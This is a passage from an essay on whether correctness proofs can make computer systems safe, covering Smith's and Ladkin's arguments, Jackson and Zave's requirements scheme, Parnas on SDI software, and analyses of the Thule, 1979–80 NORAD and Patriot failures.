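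Ladkin is right about the jacket. Similarly, the statement "missiles return echoes of this type" is true although it leaves out the moon. But a warning system relies on the claim that *only* missiles return such echoes. That claim covers everything within range of the radar, including things its author never considered, and it is false because the moon returns such echoes too. Arguments that a system is safe often depend on claims containing "only" or "nothing else", and leaving something out can make those claims false.

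### Requirements about numbers

Ladkin's strongest example is mathematics. He appeals to the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who holds that someone looking at a bowl of five oranges directly perceives a set of five things. If she is right, the number is a feature of the bowl, and anyone who does arithmetic about the oranges is reasoning about the world. Ladkin doesn't insist on her view. When a program's subject is mathematics alone, as with finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, the question of how mathematics relates to oranges doesn't come up. People can then prove that the program meets its requirement, assuming the chip behaves as specified.

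Smith had more or less conceded this, so Ladkin is right that Smith's general claim has exceptions. But they are narrow, and even in those cases the requirement may not be what people wanted, as the factoring program showed.

Ladkin asks which other systems can do without stand-ins and gives only a partial answer: some mathematical programs, and some "boring systems" whose specifications contain only safety properties, which require that certain things never happen.

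### Broken hardware and human operators

Ladkin offers two devices for keeping a specification rigorous when parts of the system are unreliable. The first deals with hardware. Let P be the condition that the system must fulfil when its hardware works, and suppose that someone has proved that the program guarantees P on working hardware. The designers then specify the whole system by the weaker condition Q:

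Q: either the hardware has failed, or P.

A machine with a burnt-out chip satisfies Q whatever it does. Ladkin uses this to diagnose faults. If the system satisfies Q but P is false, the hardware must have failed, so an engineer needs to change a board, and the programmers don't need to check their code.

The second device is for systems with people in them. The specification of such a system should take the form "if the operator does such and such, then the system and its surroundings will satisfy such and such". If the operator's part is described exactly, the whole statement is as rigorous as one about a machine alone. In response to Smith's doubts about describing people formally, Ladkin says that he has specified parts of the flight crew's manual for the Airbus A320 in this way. He admits that making sure the operator does his part is harder, and cites the crash of an A320 at Habsheim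 in France, but he regards this as separate from logical rigor.

Both devices let us prove something exact about an unreliable system, as Ladkin wants, and help us find what was at fault afterward. But they turn the difficult part into a condition, and people living near a missile base want to know whether that condition is true. Smith also complains that such conditionals describe only the machine. Ladkin can fairly answer that this is a fault of particular specifications, since he could write his conditional so that its second half is about airplanes landing instead of voltages.

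Ladkin admits that no similar device protects a system from wrong requirements. The specifier would have to write "either the requirement is not what people wanted, or P", and would need a reliable statement of what people wanted to check whether the first half is true.

### What is left of Smith's argument

Ladkin calls requirements the logical weak point of a computer system. Leveson, in the column that egdaylight quotes, goes further and writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Ladkin also writes that nobody may be able to establish precisely that two of Smith's own examples, the drug dispenser and the missile early-warning system, do what their users intend. He adds that bridges raise the same question, but that requirements are much harder to get right for computers and that users find it much harder to adjust to a computer's inadequacies.

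So Smith's claim about all systems fails for at least some that do pure mathematics, but his claim about the systems he came to Budapest to discuss survives a determined critic's objections. Ladkin thinks one can reach the same warning by thinking about requirements, without discussing models. That seems right, and it makes the warning harder to dismiss, because it no longer depends on a disputed theory of how thought relates to the world.

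*The Role Of Models In Computer Science* (Fetzer 1999) starts from Smith's paper and identifies more models than Smith did. Fetzer, by then well known for denying that anyone can verify a running program, regarded a specification as a model of a problem and a program as a model of a possible solution. He held that both presuppose some way of conceiving the world. He also regarded programming languages as models. High-level languages, in which people write most programs, model an abstract machine, and low-level languages, which are close to a chip's own instructions, model a physical machine.

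Ladkin would say that Fetzer uses "model" so broadly that Smith's claim becomes uninteresting, and for specifications he would have a point. Fetzer's scheme is more useful for the relation between the program and the machine, which Smith's diagram put in one box. If a low-level program is a model of a physical machine, a proof can also misdescribe the machine, even when everything it assumes about missiles or patients is true.

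### Outputs and effects

In 1989, McCarthy borrowed a helpful distinction from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who separated commanding someone to do something from getting him to do it. The first depends on what the speaker says, and the second on what happens next. McCarthy proposed two corresponding kinds of specification.

McCarthy's example is a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect requests to land, whether a plane has cleared the runway, whether one plane is too close to the next, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or instruct him to follow another plane or slow down. What McCarthy calls an illocutionary specification relates these inputs, these outputs and the program's internal records to one another. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question,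 which one can settle from the program's text and the properties of the programming language.

One perlocutionary specification is that the airplanes land safely. This depends on whether the sensors are accurate, the radio works, the pilots obey, the planes function, and no planes turn up that are not using the system. McCarthy says that whether the program meets this specification can be a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and airplanes behave. With such a theory, he concludes, verification is just another branch of applied mathematics, with the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as the others. A year later, in *Elephant 2000*, which describes a programming language based on speech acts, McCarthy (1990) used the plainer names "input-output specification" and "accomplishment specification".

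McCarthy also suggested that a theory of the world might let people prove that a program that meets the first kind of specification also meets the second. He didn't develop the idea, but Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out how to do it.

### The turnstile at the zoo

Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic questions, such as who controls an event and what it means to refine a requirement. Their first joint paper on the subject appeared in 1992. They separate the machine (the computer with its program) from the environment (the part of the world where people will feel its effects). A requirement is about the environment only. Zoo owners, for example, want people to pay before they come in, and have no particular interest in the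 states of a computer.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a turnstile as its main example. A visitor puts in a coin and pushes the barrier partway, and the barrier then turns by itself and lets him in. The first requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The computer can detect coins and pushes, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries. A programmer therefore cannot work from the requirement until someone restates it in terms of events that the computer can detect or control.

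Facts about the turnstile make this possible. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes. It is therefore enough to ensure that

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The turnstile ensures the first inequality. To maintain the second, the program must prevent a push whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and it can do this because nobody can push a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave rely on this only if the locking and unlocking signals alternate, beginning with an unlock, since they do not know what the mechanism does otherwise. Hydraulic damping in the barrier delays each entry by at least 750 milliseconds after the push, and the next push by at least 10 more, so the program has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. It may be better to wait for most of that time, since another coin might arrive and make locking unnecessary.

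The second requirement is that the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid. To meet it, Jackson and Zave specify that whenever someone has paid and the barrier is locked, the program must unlock it within 250 milliseconds.

They keep two kinds of statement strictly apart. Statements in the indicative mood describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does, such as the alternation of pushes and entries. These are the domain assumptions. Statements in the optative mood express wishes, which the machine is there to fulfil, and both the requirement and the specification are of this kind. If we call the domain assumptions W, for world (Jackson and Zave use E, for environment), the specification S and the requirement R, then the aim is to show that

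W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from the statements on its left by logic alone. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) explains why he and Zave chose this relation over the weaker statement "if W and S, then R". The weaker statement may be a further claim about the environment, true only because of some fact nobody has written down. With ⊢, every fact about the world that the argument uses must appear in W.

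*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter et al., 2000), which Jackson and Zave co-wrote, condensed the scheme for a wider readership. Students at the University of Waterloo still learn the scheme's vocabulary from the university's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson.

### The radar alarm

Neither of the two papers by Jackson and Zave just described cites Smith, but we can apply their scheme to his moon example. A much simplified radar alarm might check for one kind of echo, called type E here.

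- W: only missiles return echoes of type E.
- S: the alarm sounds only when the radar receives an echo of type E.
- R: the alarm sounds only for missiles.

R follows from W and S. If the alarm sounds, then by S the radar has received an echo of type E, and by W a missile returned that echo. No later discovery about the sky can make this proof invalid.

Now suppose the moon rises and returns an echo of type E. The machine sounds the alarm, as S allows. W is false and R fails, but the proof is still valid because it showed only that R would be true if W and S were. If programmers had also proved that the program meets S, that proof would still be valid too.

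The scheme helps locate the fault, much as Ladkin's clause about hardware did. If the machine met S and the alarm still sounded for something other than a missile, W must be false, and an astronomer is better placed than a programmer to correct it. The astronomer might change W to "only missiles and the moon return echoes of type E". R no longer follows from S and the new W, so the designers must find a way for the machine to tell missiles from the moon and add it to S.

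The example has another gap, unrelated to the moon. An alarm with its bell disconnected satisfies both S and R, since it never sounds. The designers also want the alarm to sound for every missile, which requires a second set of statements in which W includes the assumption that every missile returns an echo of type E. Neither the scheme nor a valid proof revealed that R omitted this requirement.

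The turnstile example has a similar gap. Jackson and Zave give each basic term a designation, an informal rule for recognizing what the term refers to. They designate an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gets into the zoo. A boy who climbs over the barrier has not made an entry in this sense, so the requirement that entries never exceed coins is still met even though he got in without paying.

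### Whether writing W down answers Smith

Writing W down lets people check it. Jackson and Zave point out that observation could disprove their assumptions about the turnstile, for instance if somebody managed to push twice in a row. Jackson adds that engineers should go through the assumptions with people who know the environment. Sometimes the exercise shows that no program could meet the requirement. Suppose an elevator's owner wants it to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary elevator equipment cannot tell passengers apart, so the owner needs different equipment before anyone writes a program.

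Jackson's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen when nobody states such an assumption. Smith had mentioned the plant because of its operators' mistakes. Jackson says an indicator contributed to the accident by showing that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so its designers were in effect assuming that the valve always responded correctly to the magnet. Jackson thinks a clear designation of "the valve is shut" would have made that mistake harder to make.

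An assumption can also be explicit in the design and still be false. An airliner's computer has to infer from sensors that the plane has landed. On the A320 that crashed at Warsaw in 1993, according to the University of Bielefeld, the logic allowed reverse thrust and the panels that destroy lift to operate only if switches on the landing gear registered both main wheels on the ground, or if one wheel was on the ground and turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The plane came in fast on a flooded runway, so its wings were still carrying much of its weight and its tires skimmed over the water. Proving that the program followed this logic would not have shortened the resulting delay, which *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* puts at about nine seconds.

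Jackson accepts that even careful engineers may get W wrong. He writes that there may be no end to the exceptions to a general statement about the environment, which is close to what Smith said about models. Designations also have borderline cases, so there is an "inevitable error factor" between the world and any formal description of it, which limits the accuracy of any claim that a system will meet its requirements. A new system may also change people's habits and so falsify assumptions that were true before. In his book *Software Requirements & Specifications*, Jackson says that software describes a machine that has to fit into "the world of concrete reality", and he puts careful description ahead of proof.

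So the scheme turns Smith's general question of how a model relates to the world into particular ones, such as whether anything besides a missile returns this echo, but it does not supply the theory he found missing. This helps when people can answer the particular questions. An engineer can examine the turnstile's damping and lock in an afternoon, and both will probably behave the same way next year. The assumption about radar echoes is harder to check because it covers everything that might ever pass through the beam. In a war, that includes decoys, and an enemy who learned what W was would know what kind to build.

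## Missile warning and missile defense failures, sorted by cause

Smith believes that systems "so commonly fail" because of faults in the model. His main example is the alarm at Thule in Greenland, but he also mentions two later American false alarms that began inside the computers, one with test data and one with a faulty chip. These three cases, together with a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and the failure of an American missile defense battery in 1991, provide a first test of his claim.

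### Signals from the wrong source

The radar station at Thule, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, had been operating for five days when the moon set off the alarm on October 5, 1960. According to *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (Electronics World, August 1960), the radars covered two fan-shaped regions of the sky, and a missile would pass through both within seconds. Computers would calculate its position and velocity from the echoes in each fan. Because a missile coasts after its engines stop, the computers could then work out where and when it would land.

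A radar measures an object's distance by timing its echo. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second and have to go out and back, so each second of delay corresponds to about 93,000 miles of distance. But the radar sends one pulse after another, and if the pulses are all alike, nothing in an echo shows which one produced it. If an echo returns after the next pulse has gone out, the radar measures the delay from the wrong pulse, and the object seems much too close.

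Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds. It can measure distances up to 3,720 miles, enough for a system with a range of about 3,000 miles. The moon is about 239,000 miles away, so its echo takes 2.57 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses, the last of them only 10 milliseconds earlier. The moon appears to be 930 miles away if the delay is measured from that last pulse.

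This is probably what happened at Thule. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, reports that engineers later modified the equipment to reject the moon's echoes based on their 2.5-second delay.

Accounts differ about how serious the alarm was. Wright writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, received signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Smith also describes a large contingent of missiles and credits common sense with preventing a devastating counterattack. His source is a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, who relied on newspaper stories from December 1960.

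*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a secret history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Defense Department, gives a calmer account. Echoes from the moon appeared in one of Thule's radar fans, and somebody misidentified them as a possible missile threat. But the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false.

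Their account is only a few sentences long and does not explain how the officers reached this judgment, so Khrushchev's visit to New York may well have mattered as much as Smith says. But the equipment also gave the officers a reason for doubt, because the impact points were missing. If the moon appeared in only one fan, the computers may have lacked the second measurement they needed to predict them. The story is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly started a war, but it is still good evidence for Smith's point about models, which requires only that the system gave an alarm for something its designers had left out.

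Whether a correctness proof would have caught the problem depends on the specification. A proof that the program correctly converts the delay since the last pulse into a distance would have succeeded whether or not the radar picked up the moon. A proof that the program reports the object's true distance would have needed an extra premise, that every echo returns before the next pulse goes out. That premise is false, and writing it down might have led somebody to ask what more distant object is large enough to return an echo. Smith's doubt that a proof would have helped is therefore too pessimistic about the second kind of proof, though nobody can know whether the right person would have read the premise.

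A similar assumption seems to have failed in September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he judged the report false. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds and the system misidentified it as the heat of rocket engines. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) mentions only a malfunction and credits Petrov's doubt alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates his role, since his job was to report an attack and other people would have had to decide how to respond.

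If sunlight was the cause, the false domain assumption was that only rocket engines produce such a signal. A proof about the recognition software would not have tested that assumption.

The Americans knew that their own satellites had this weakness. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that various things in the atmosphere and on the ground look like missiles in infrared, and that the sensors must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch. The system therefore also relied on radar. Officers could assume that only a missile produces both a certain infrared signal and a matching radar track, which is safer than assuming that only a missile produces the infrared signal. Waiting for radar took time, because the radars would detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after the satellites did, in a flight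 of about half an hour.

### False attacks from inside the computers

On November 9, 1979, screens at four American command centers showed what looked like an all-out Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern was exactly what operators would expect from a Soviet attempt to destroy American command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president was to command US forces in a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

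In Smith's account, an operator mounted a training tape on a backup computer, which then happened to take over when the main one ran into a problem. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects the wrong-tape story, which came from Pentagon briefings. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. In March 1980 NORAD's commander told the Air Force that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and he later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be repeated.

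The warning software treated all its data as describing current events. When it received data about a simulated attack, it displayed the attack, as its specification presumably required, so proving this part of the software correct would not have prevented the alarm. A more useful specification would have required that test data never reach the live display. If the software contained a path between the two, an attempt to prove that it met this requirement would have failed. If someone made the connection by hand, the proof could have been valid and the alarm would still have happened. Since nobody reproduced the failure, there is no way to tell which happened.

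In practice, nobody could have attempted such a proof for the whole system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, counted 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions.

NORAD knew about the risk without needing a proof. According to the National Security Archive, it had already asked for a separate computer for its tests but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test facility. Unlike the designers who failed to think of the moon, the people in charge here knew that the assumption was doubtful and kept relying on it.

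The next alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

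Hart and Goldwater trace these numbers to a chip in the equipment that converted NORAD's warnings into messages. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending.

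Within minutes the officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the false alarms of this period.

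The Pentagon blamed the alarm on the failure of a 46-cent chip. If so, a correctness proof would not have prevented it, because such proofs assume working hardware, and Smith's argument about models would not apply either. Smith mentions the alarm only as an example of hardware trouble. The evidence against the chip was good but not conclusive. The false data returned on June 6, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, but the secretary of defense told President Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

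The chip was only part of the cause. The Pentagon mentioned "faulty message design", and GAO's 1981 report blamed a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. Engineers could have required that no single faulty component be able to turn a line check into an attack warning. The design of the old message format violates this requirement, since one wrong digit is enough. Trying to prove that the system met the requirement would have exposed the flaw without anyone having to guess which chip would fail. NORAD later gave the line check a format with no field for missile counts, and added error-detecting codes so that receivers could detect digits changed in transmission.

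According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied both alarms, thinks officials blamed cheap chips and people who loaded the wrong tape because they were reluctant to admit organizational failings.

### The Patriot's clock

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the nearby air base, but no Patriots were launched. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official account for Congress, attributes the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

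When a Patriot radar first detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of detection to calculate where it should appear next. The radar then processes only the echoes from a window around that point. GAO calls this window the range gate. An object inside it counts as a Scud, and the system can engage it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system discards the echoes from the missile.

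The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To use the count in its predictions, the computer had to convert it to seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 1/10. One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal:

1/10 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… (binary)

The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it had to cut the expansion off. GAO gives the total error after various running times but not the error in a single tenth, which we can find by division. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths and the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds short, so each tenth was short by about 0.000000095 seconds. Cutting the expansion after 23 binary places gives the same figure, which suggests that one of the 24 bits held the sign:

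1/10 − 838,860/8,388,608 ≈ 0.00000009537

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

After 100 hours, the computer calculated the elapsed time as 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000. GAO lists how far the window had shifted from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
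| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift in the tracking window is the time error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 meters a second, but its text gives the Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly 1,680 meters a second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, still too large for the Patriot to track the Scud. Israeli crews had recorded a shift of 20 percent of the window after eight hours, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The error grows at a constant rate, so the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the center of the window was two and a half window-widths from where it should have been.

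GAO's explanation leaves unclear why the clock error did not cancel out. A prediction depends on the time between two moments, so if both clock readings contained nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other would remove almost all of it. For the window to move this far, the program must have combined the faulty time with another that did not contain the same error.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. To avoid detection, it was supposed to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in a fixed position and faced missiles more than twice as fast. Either change would have reduced the margin for tracking error. By GAO's figures, the system could have run for about 60 hours before a 1,500-mile-an-hour aircraft fell outside a tracking window of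 the same size, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

### Coding error or false assumption?

Whether a proof would have caught the Patriot's fault depends on the program's specification, which GAO does not give. If the specification had required the calculated time to stay within a hundredth of a second of the true time, however long the system ran, the program would have violated it after about three hours. Anyone trying to prove that the program met this requirement would have found that the error has no upper limit. The fault would then count as an ordinary coding error, of a kind that proofs are good at finding.

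If the specification had allowed an error of 0.03 seconds and applied only to the first eight hours, the program would have met it. Its error after eight hours is 0.0275 seconds, and a careful programmer could have proved that this was within the limit. To conclude from the proof that the defense would work, one would also need the domain assumption that nobody runs a battery for more than eight hours, which was false at Dhahran. The program and the events of February 25 are the same under either specification.

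Even a proof of the stricter specification could miss the fault if it treated the stored number as exactly one tenth. The error would then lie in the trusted base.

The Army could have fixed the system either by correcting the conversion or by making the assumption true. The second option required crews to restart the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army chose to correct the software. The Patriot project office received the Israeli data on February 11 and released a corrected version on February 16, but it reached Dhahran on February 26, a day too late.

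Meanwhile, on February 21, the office had warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not specify how long. Officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target, and they had not used the Israeli data to work out how long that was. The calculation is a simple proportion, in which a shift of 20 percent after eight hours implies a shift of 50 percent after 20 hours.

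Even a perfect clock would not have guaranteed that the Patriot destroyed the Scud. GAO found in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that the documents behind the project manager's claim of success against 70 percent of Iraqi Scuds did not support it. A specification that required only an accurately placed tracking window would not have covered the interception.

### How many accidents come from requirements

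In her column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, Leveson claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, which is a stronger claim than Smith's. The reasons egdaylight quotes from the column include the lack of complete mathematical models of complex physical systems. This would explain why requirements go wrong, but it does not establish how often they cause accidents, and egdaylight reproduces no count of accidents to support "virtually all".

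GAO's broader review of critical American defense software provides some support. GAO found that defining requirements was a recurring problem and that some developers had tested their systems against inaccurate models. But it was explaining late delivery, high costs and poor performance rather than accidents.

All five cases above fit Leveson's claim if we count every missing requirement as an unsafe one. NORAD should have required that test data stay off the live display and that one bad chip could not trigger an attack warning, and the Army should have required a clock that stayed accurate for a week. But we can find a missing requirement after any accident, so even the most obvious coding error would fit the claim, because somebody could have required the program to tolerate it. We can test the claim only by checking whether the program violated its specification as it stood before the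 accident.

There is also reason to expect wrong requirements to contribute to a large share of accidents even if programmers make far more coding errors. Testers find many coding errors before a system goes into use, but they find few wrong requirements because they test against the requirements. The remaining accidents show what testing misses, but they do not show which mistakes people make most often. Nor do they show that proofs are unnecessary, since coding errors might return if people stopped looking for them.

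Smith presumably chose the moonrise because it illustrates his point so well. A fairer sample is the list that Hart and Goldwater give of every threat assessment conference in 1979 and 1980, the stage at which NORAD brought in senior officers. There were four. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines as a training exercise, and one of them seemed at first as if it might reach the United States. The other two conferences were about the test data and the chip. (GAO's 1981 report also counts the repeat on June 6.)

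Two of the four failures began with sensors responding to something real in the sky, and the other two began inside the computers. GAO called the computer failures, which involved the test data and the chip, preventable. It expected false reports of launches to occur again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", a view Smith shared.

Sensors set off far more of the lesser alarms than computer or communications faults did. From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences, all prompted by physical phenomena that a sensor had picked up or by changes to the sensors' setup. It held another 147 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers and communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. Most of the misleading signals were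 not system failures, because NORAD expected them and had a routine for dismissing them. The figures would favor Smith if every misleading signal counted as a failure.

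## What proofs could have offered Strategic Defense Initiative software

Smith's argument applies to any computer system that rests on a model. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, asked what proofs could do for the Strategic Defense Initiative's software. David Parnas was a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. On June 28, 1985, the day the physicians' congress opened in Budapest, he resigned from the Pentagon's panel on computing for missile defense battle management. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, including one on program verification.

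Parnas accepted that programs and specifications are mathematical objects, so it makes sense to ask for a proof that a program meets its specification. But he found it inconceivable that anyone could give a convincing proof for even a small portion of the missile defense software. Better tools could address some of his reasons, such as the small size of the programs people had verified, but designers still wouldn't know what an enemy's decoys would look like.

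### What people had managed to prove

Parnas wrote that verification researchers in 1985 considered a 500-line program large, though it was small by the standards of missile defense. The proofs he had seen were for programs well under that length that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. These programs also avoided side effects, the changes that a piece of a program makes to variables outside itself, although practical programmers depend on them. He had never seen a proof of a program like one that models the earth's gravity field, which is longer, has a less tidy specification, and is often written in a language whose meaning is hard to state formally.

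The survey *Program Verification* describes the usual design of a mechanical verifier, a tool that helps prove programs correct. The programmer attaches assertions to the program, one part of the verifier turns them into formulas, and another part tries to prove the formulas. A program that computes a factorial in a loop yields three formulas, which match the three steps of the division proof. Parnas judged that such tools could handle only programs several orders of magnitude smaller than the battle management system.

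The practical methods also worked only for sequential programs, which do one thing at a time. Suppose two processes each execute x := x + 1 on a shared variable that starts at 0. If one finishes before the other begins, x ends at 2. But a machine may carry out the command by reading x, adding 1 and storing the result. If both processes read 0 before either stores a result, each stores 1, and x ends at 1. Each process satisfies its Hoare triple when run alone, so a proof about the two together must also account for the order of their steps. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Parnas knew of techniques for shared variables, but they were harder to use than those for sequential programs or for processes that only exchange messages.

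*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) similarly reported that proving programs as complex as those that analyze satellite data in real time was well beyond the state of the art. Alan Borning, a computer scientist, had presented an early version of the article to the physicians' congress in 1984, a year before Smith spoke there. By 1989, in the most ambitious proofs of the decade, a group in Austin, Texas, had linked machine-checked proofs of a small microprocessor, an assembler and a compiler for a simple language. Together these covered the path from a program's text down to the design of the circuits, but all the parts were small and the group had designed them with proof in mind.

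The panel that Parnas had left did not dispute his assessment. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent August 13 with the panel, reported in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985) that its members accepted that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and program verification together would not produce the software then under discussion. They had not given up and hoped to change the problem, perhaps by designing the whole defense to suit the software. That might have led to smaller, more separate programs, which would have been easier to verify.

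### Specifying an attack nobody has seen

Parnas wrote that even if size were no obstacle, a proof would be meaningless because there was no specification to prove the software against. If someone did write a specification, nobody could prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected.

This is close to Smith's conclusion, but the two men disagreed about specifications in general. Smith doubted that anybody could write down everything they want from a refrigerator. Parnas had led a Navy project, begun in 1977, to build a second version of a real-time program using the methods academics recommended. He concluded from it that people can write complete and precise requirements documents for military software. The hard part was making the decisions that go into them, which is easy only for people who have already built a similar system. Nobody had built anything like a battle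 management system for missile defense.

Parnas's position is compatible with Smith's if a complete specification is one that gives the required output for every input. Such a specification could have existed for the radar at Thule and still have required an alarm when the moon rose. So experience with similar systems makes a good specification more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Parnas's objection is narrower than Smith's but harder for a supporter of missile defense to dismiss, because Parnas grants that specifications often work elsewhere.

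Parnas explained that the designers of a program that aims weapons need assumptions about its targets to choose how it recognizes objects, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. The designers of the missile defense software would not know the decoys' characteristics in advance, and the Soviet Union could change them on the day of the battle.

John McCarthy, who supported the project, agreed that the specification was missing. He wrote in one of the drafts in *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985) that the requirements were "completely undetermined" because nobody had yet chosen the devices for detecting and destroying missiles. He took this as a reason to withhold judgment. But even after further design work had settled which devices to use and how they worked, engineers still wouldn't have known what the other side would put in front of the sensors.

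McCarthy's partial answer was that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the physical environment and the enemy's weapons, which he thought made mathematical verification especially important. A simulation tests particular decoys one at a time. A specification can instead require the program to track every object whose mass and drag lie within certain limits, and a proof would then cover all of them, including combinations nobody would have thought to test. But an enemy might well build something outside those limits. The limits are an assumption about the domain, which no proof about the program can establish.

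He also noted that verification would require a program that simulates the environment and interacts with the program under test. He came close to conceding Smith's point, because the proof would be about the battle as the simulation's programmers had imagined it.

Borning called specification the hardest and most intractable problem in building such software. He adopted Smith's term "relative consistency", but described the program and the specification as equivalent, which is too strong, since a specification may allow several answers where the program gives only one. Borning also saw a use for proof before anyone writes a program. Depending on the specification language, people may be able to prove that the specification does not contradict itself and that it prescribes an action for every possible input. The second proof would catch a listed input for which nobody had specified an action.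 But he wrote that the question of whether somebody has forgotten an external event altogether lies outside any formal system.

### Computers that break during the battle

A missile defense would have to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of it. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure. He did not name the attempt, but he considered its assumptions extremely unrealistic. *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984), a report to NASA that includes a proof of correctness, describes a computer designed to tolerate hardware failures by running the same task on several processors and taking a majority vote.

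It is easy to prove that if three computers run the same correct program on the same data, and at most one of them fails, a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others. Then two or more will fail in about three flights out of a million, which may be good enough for an airplane.

In a nuclear war the failures would not be independent, because one explosion could disable all three computers. Elsewhere in his essays, Parnas listed the conditions under which he had seen programs cope with failing parts: past experience shows which failures are likely, failures are rare and statistically independent, the system has spare capacity, and missed deadlines do no lasting harm. He thought battle management met none of them. Better tools might let people prove that a system survives the loss of any ten of its thirty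 computers, but that proof would not establish that the enemy will destroy no more than ten.

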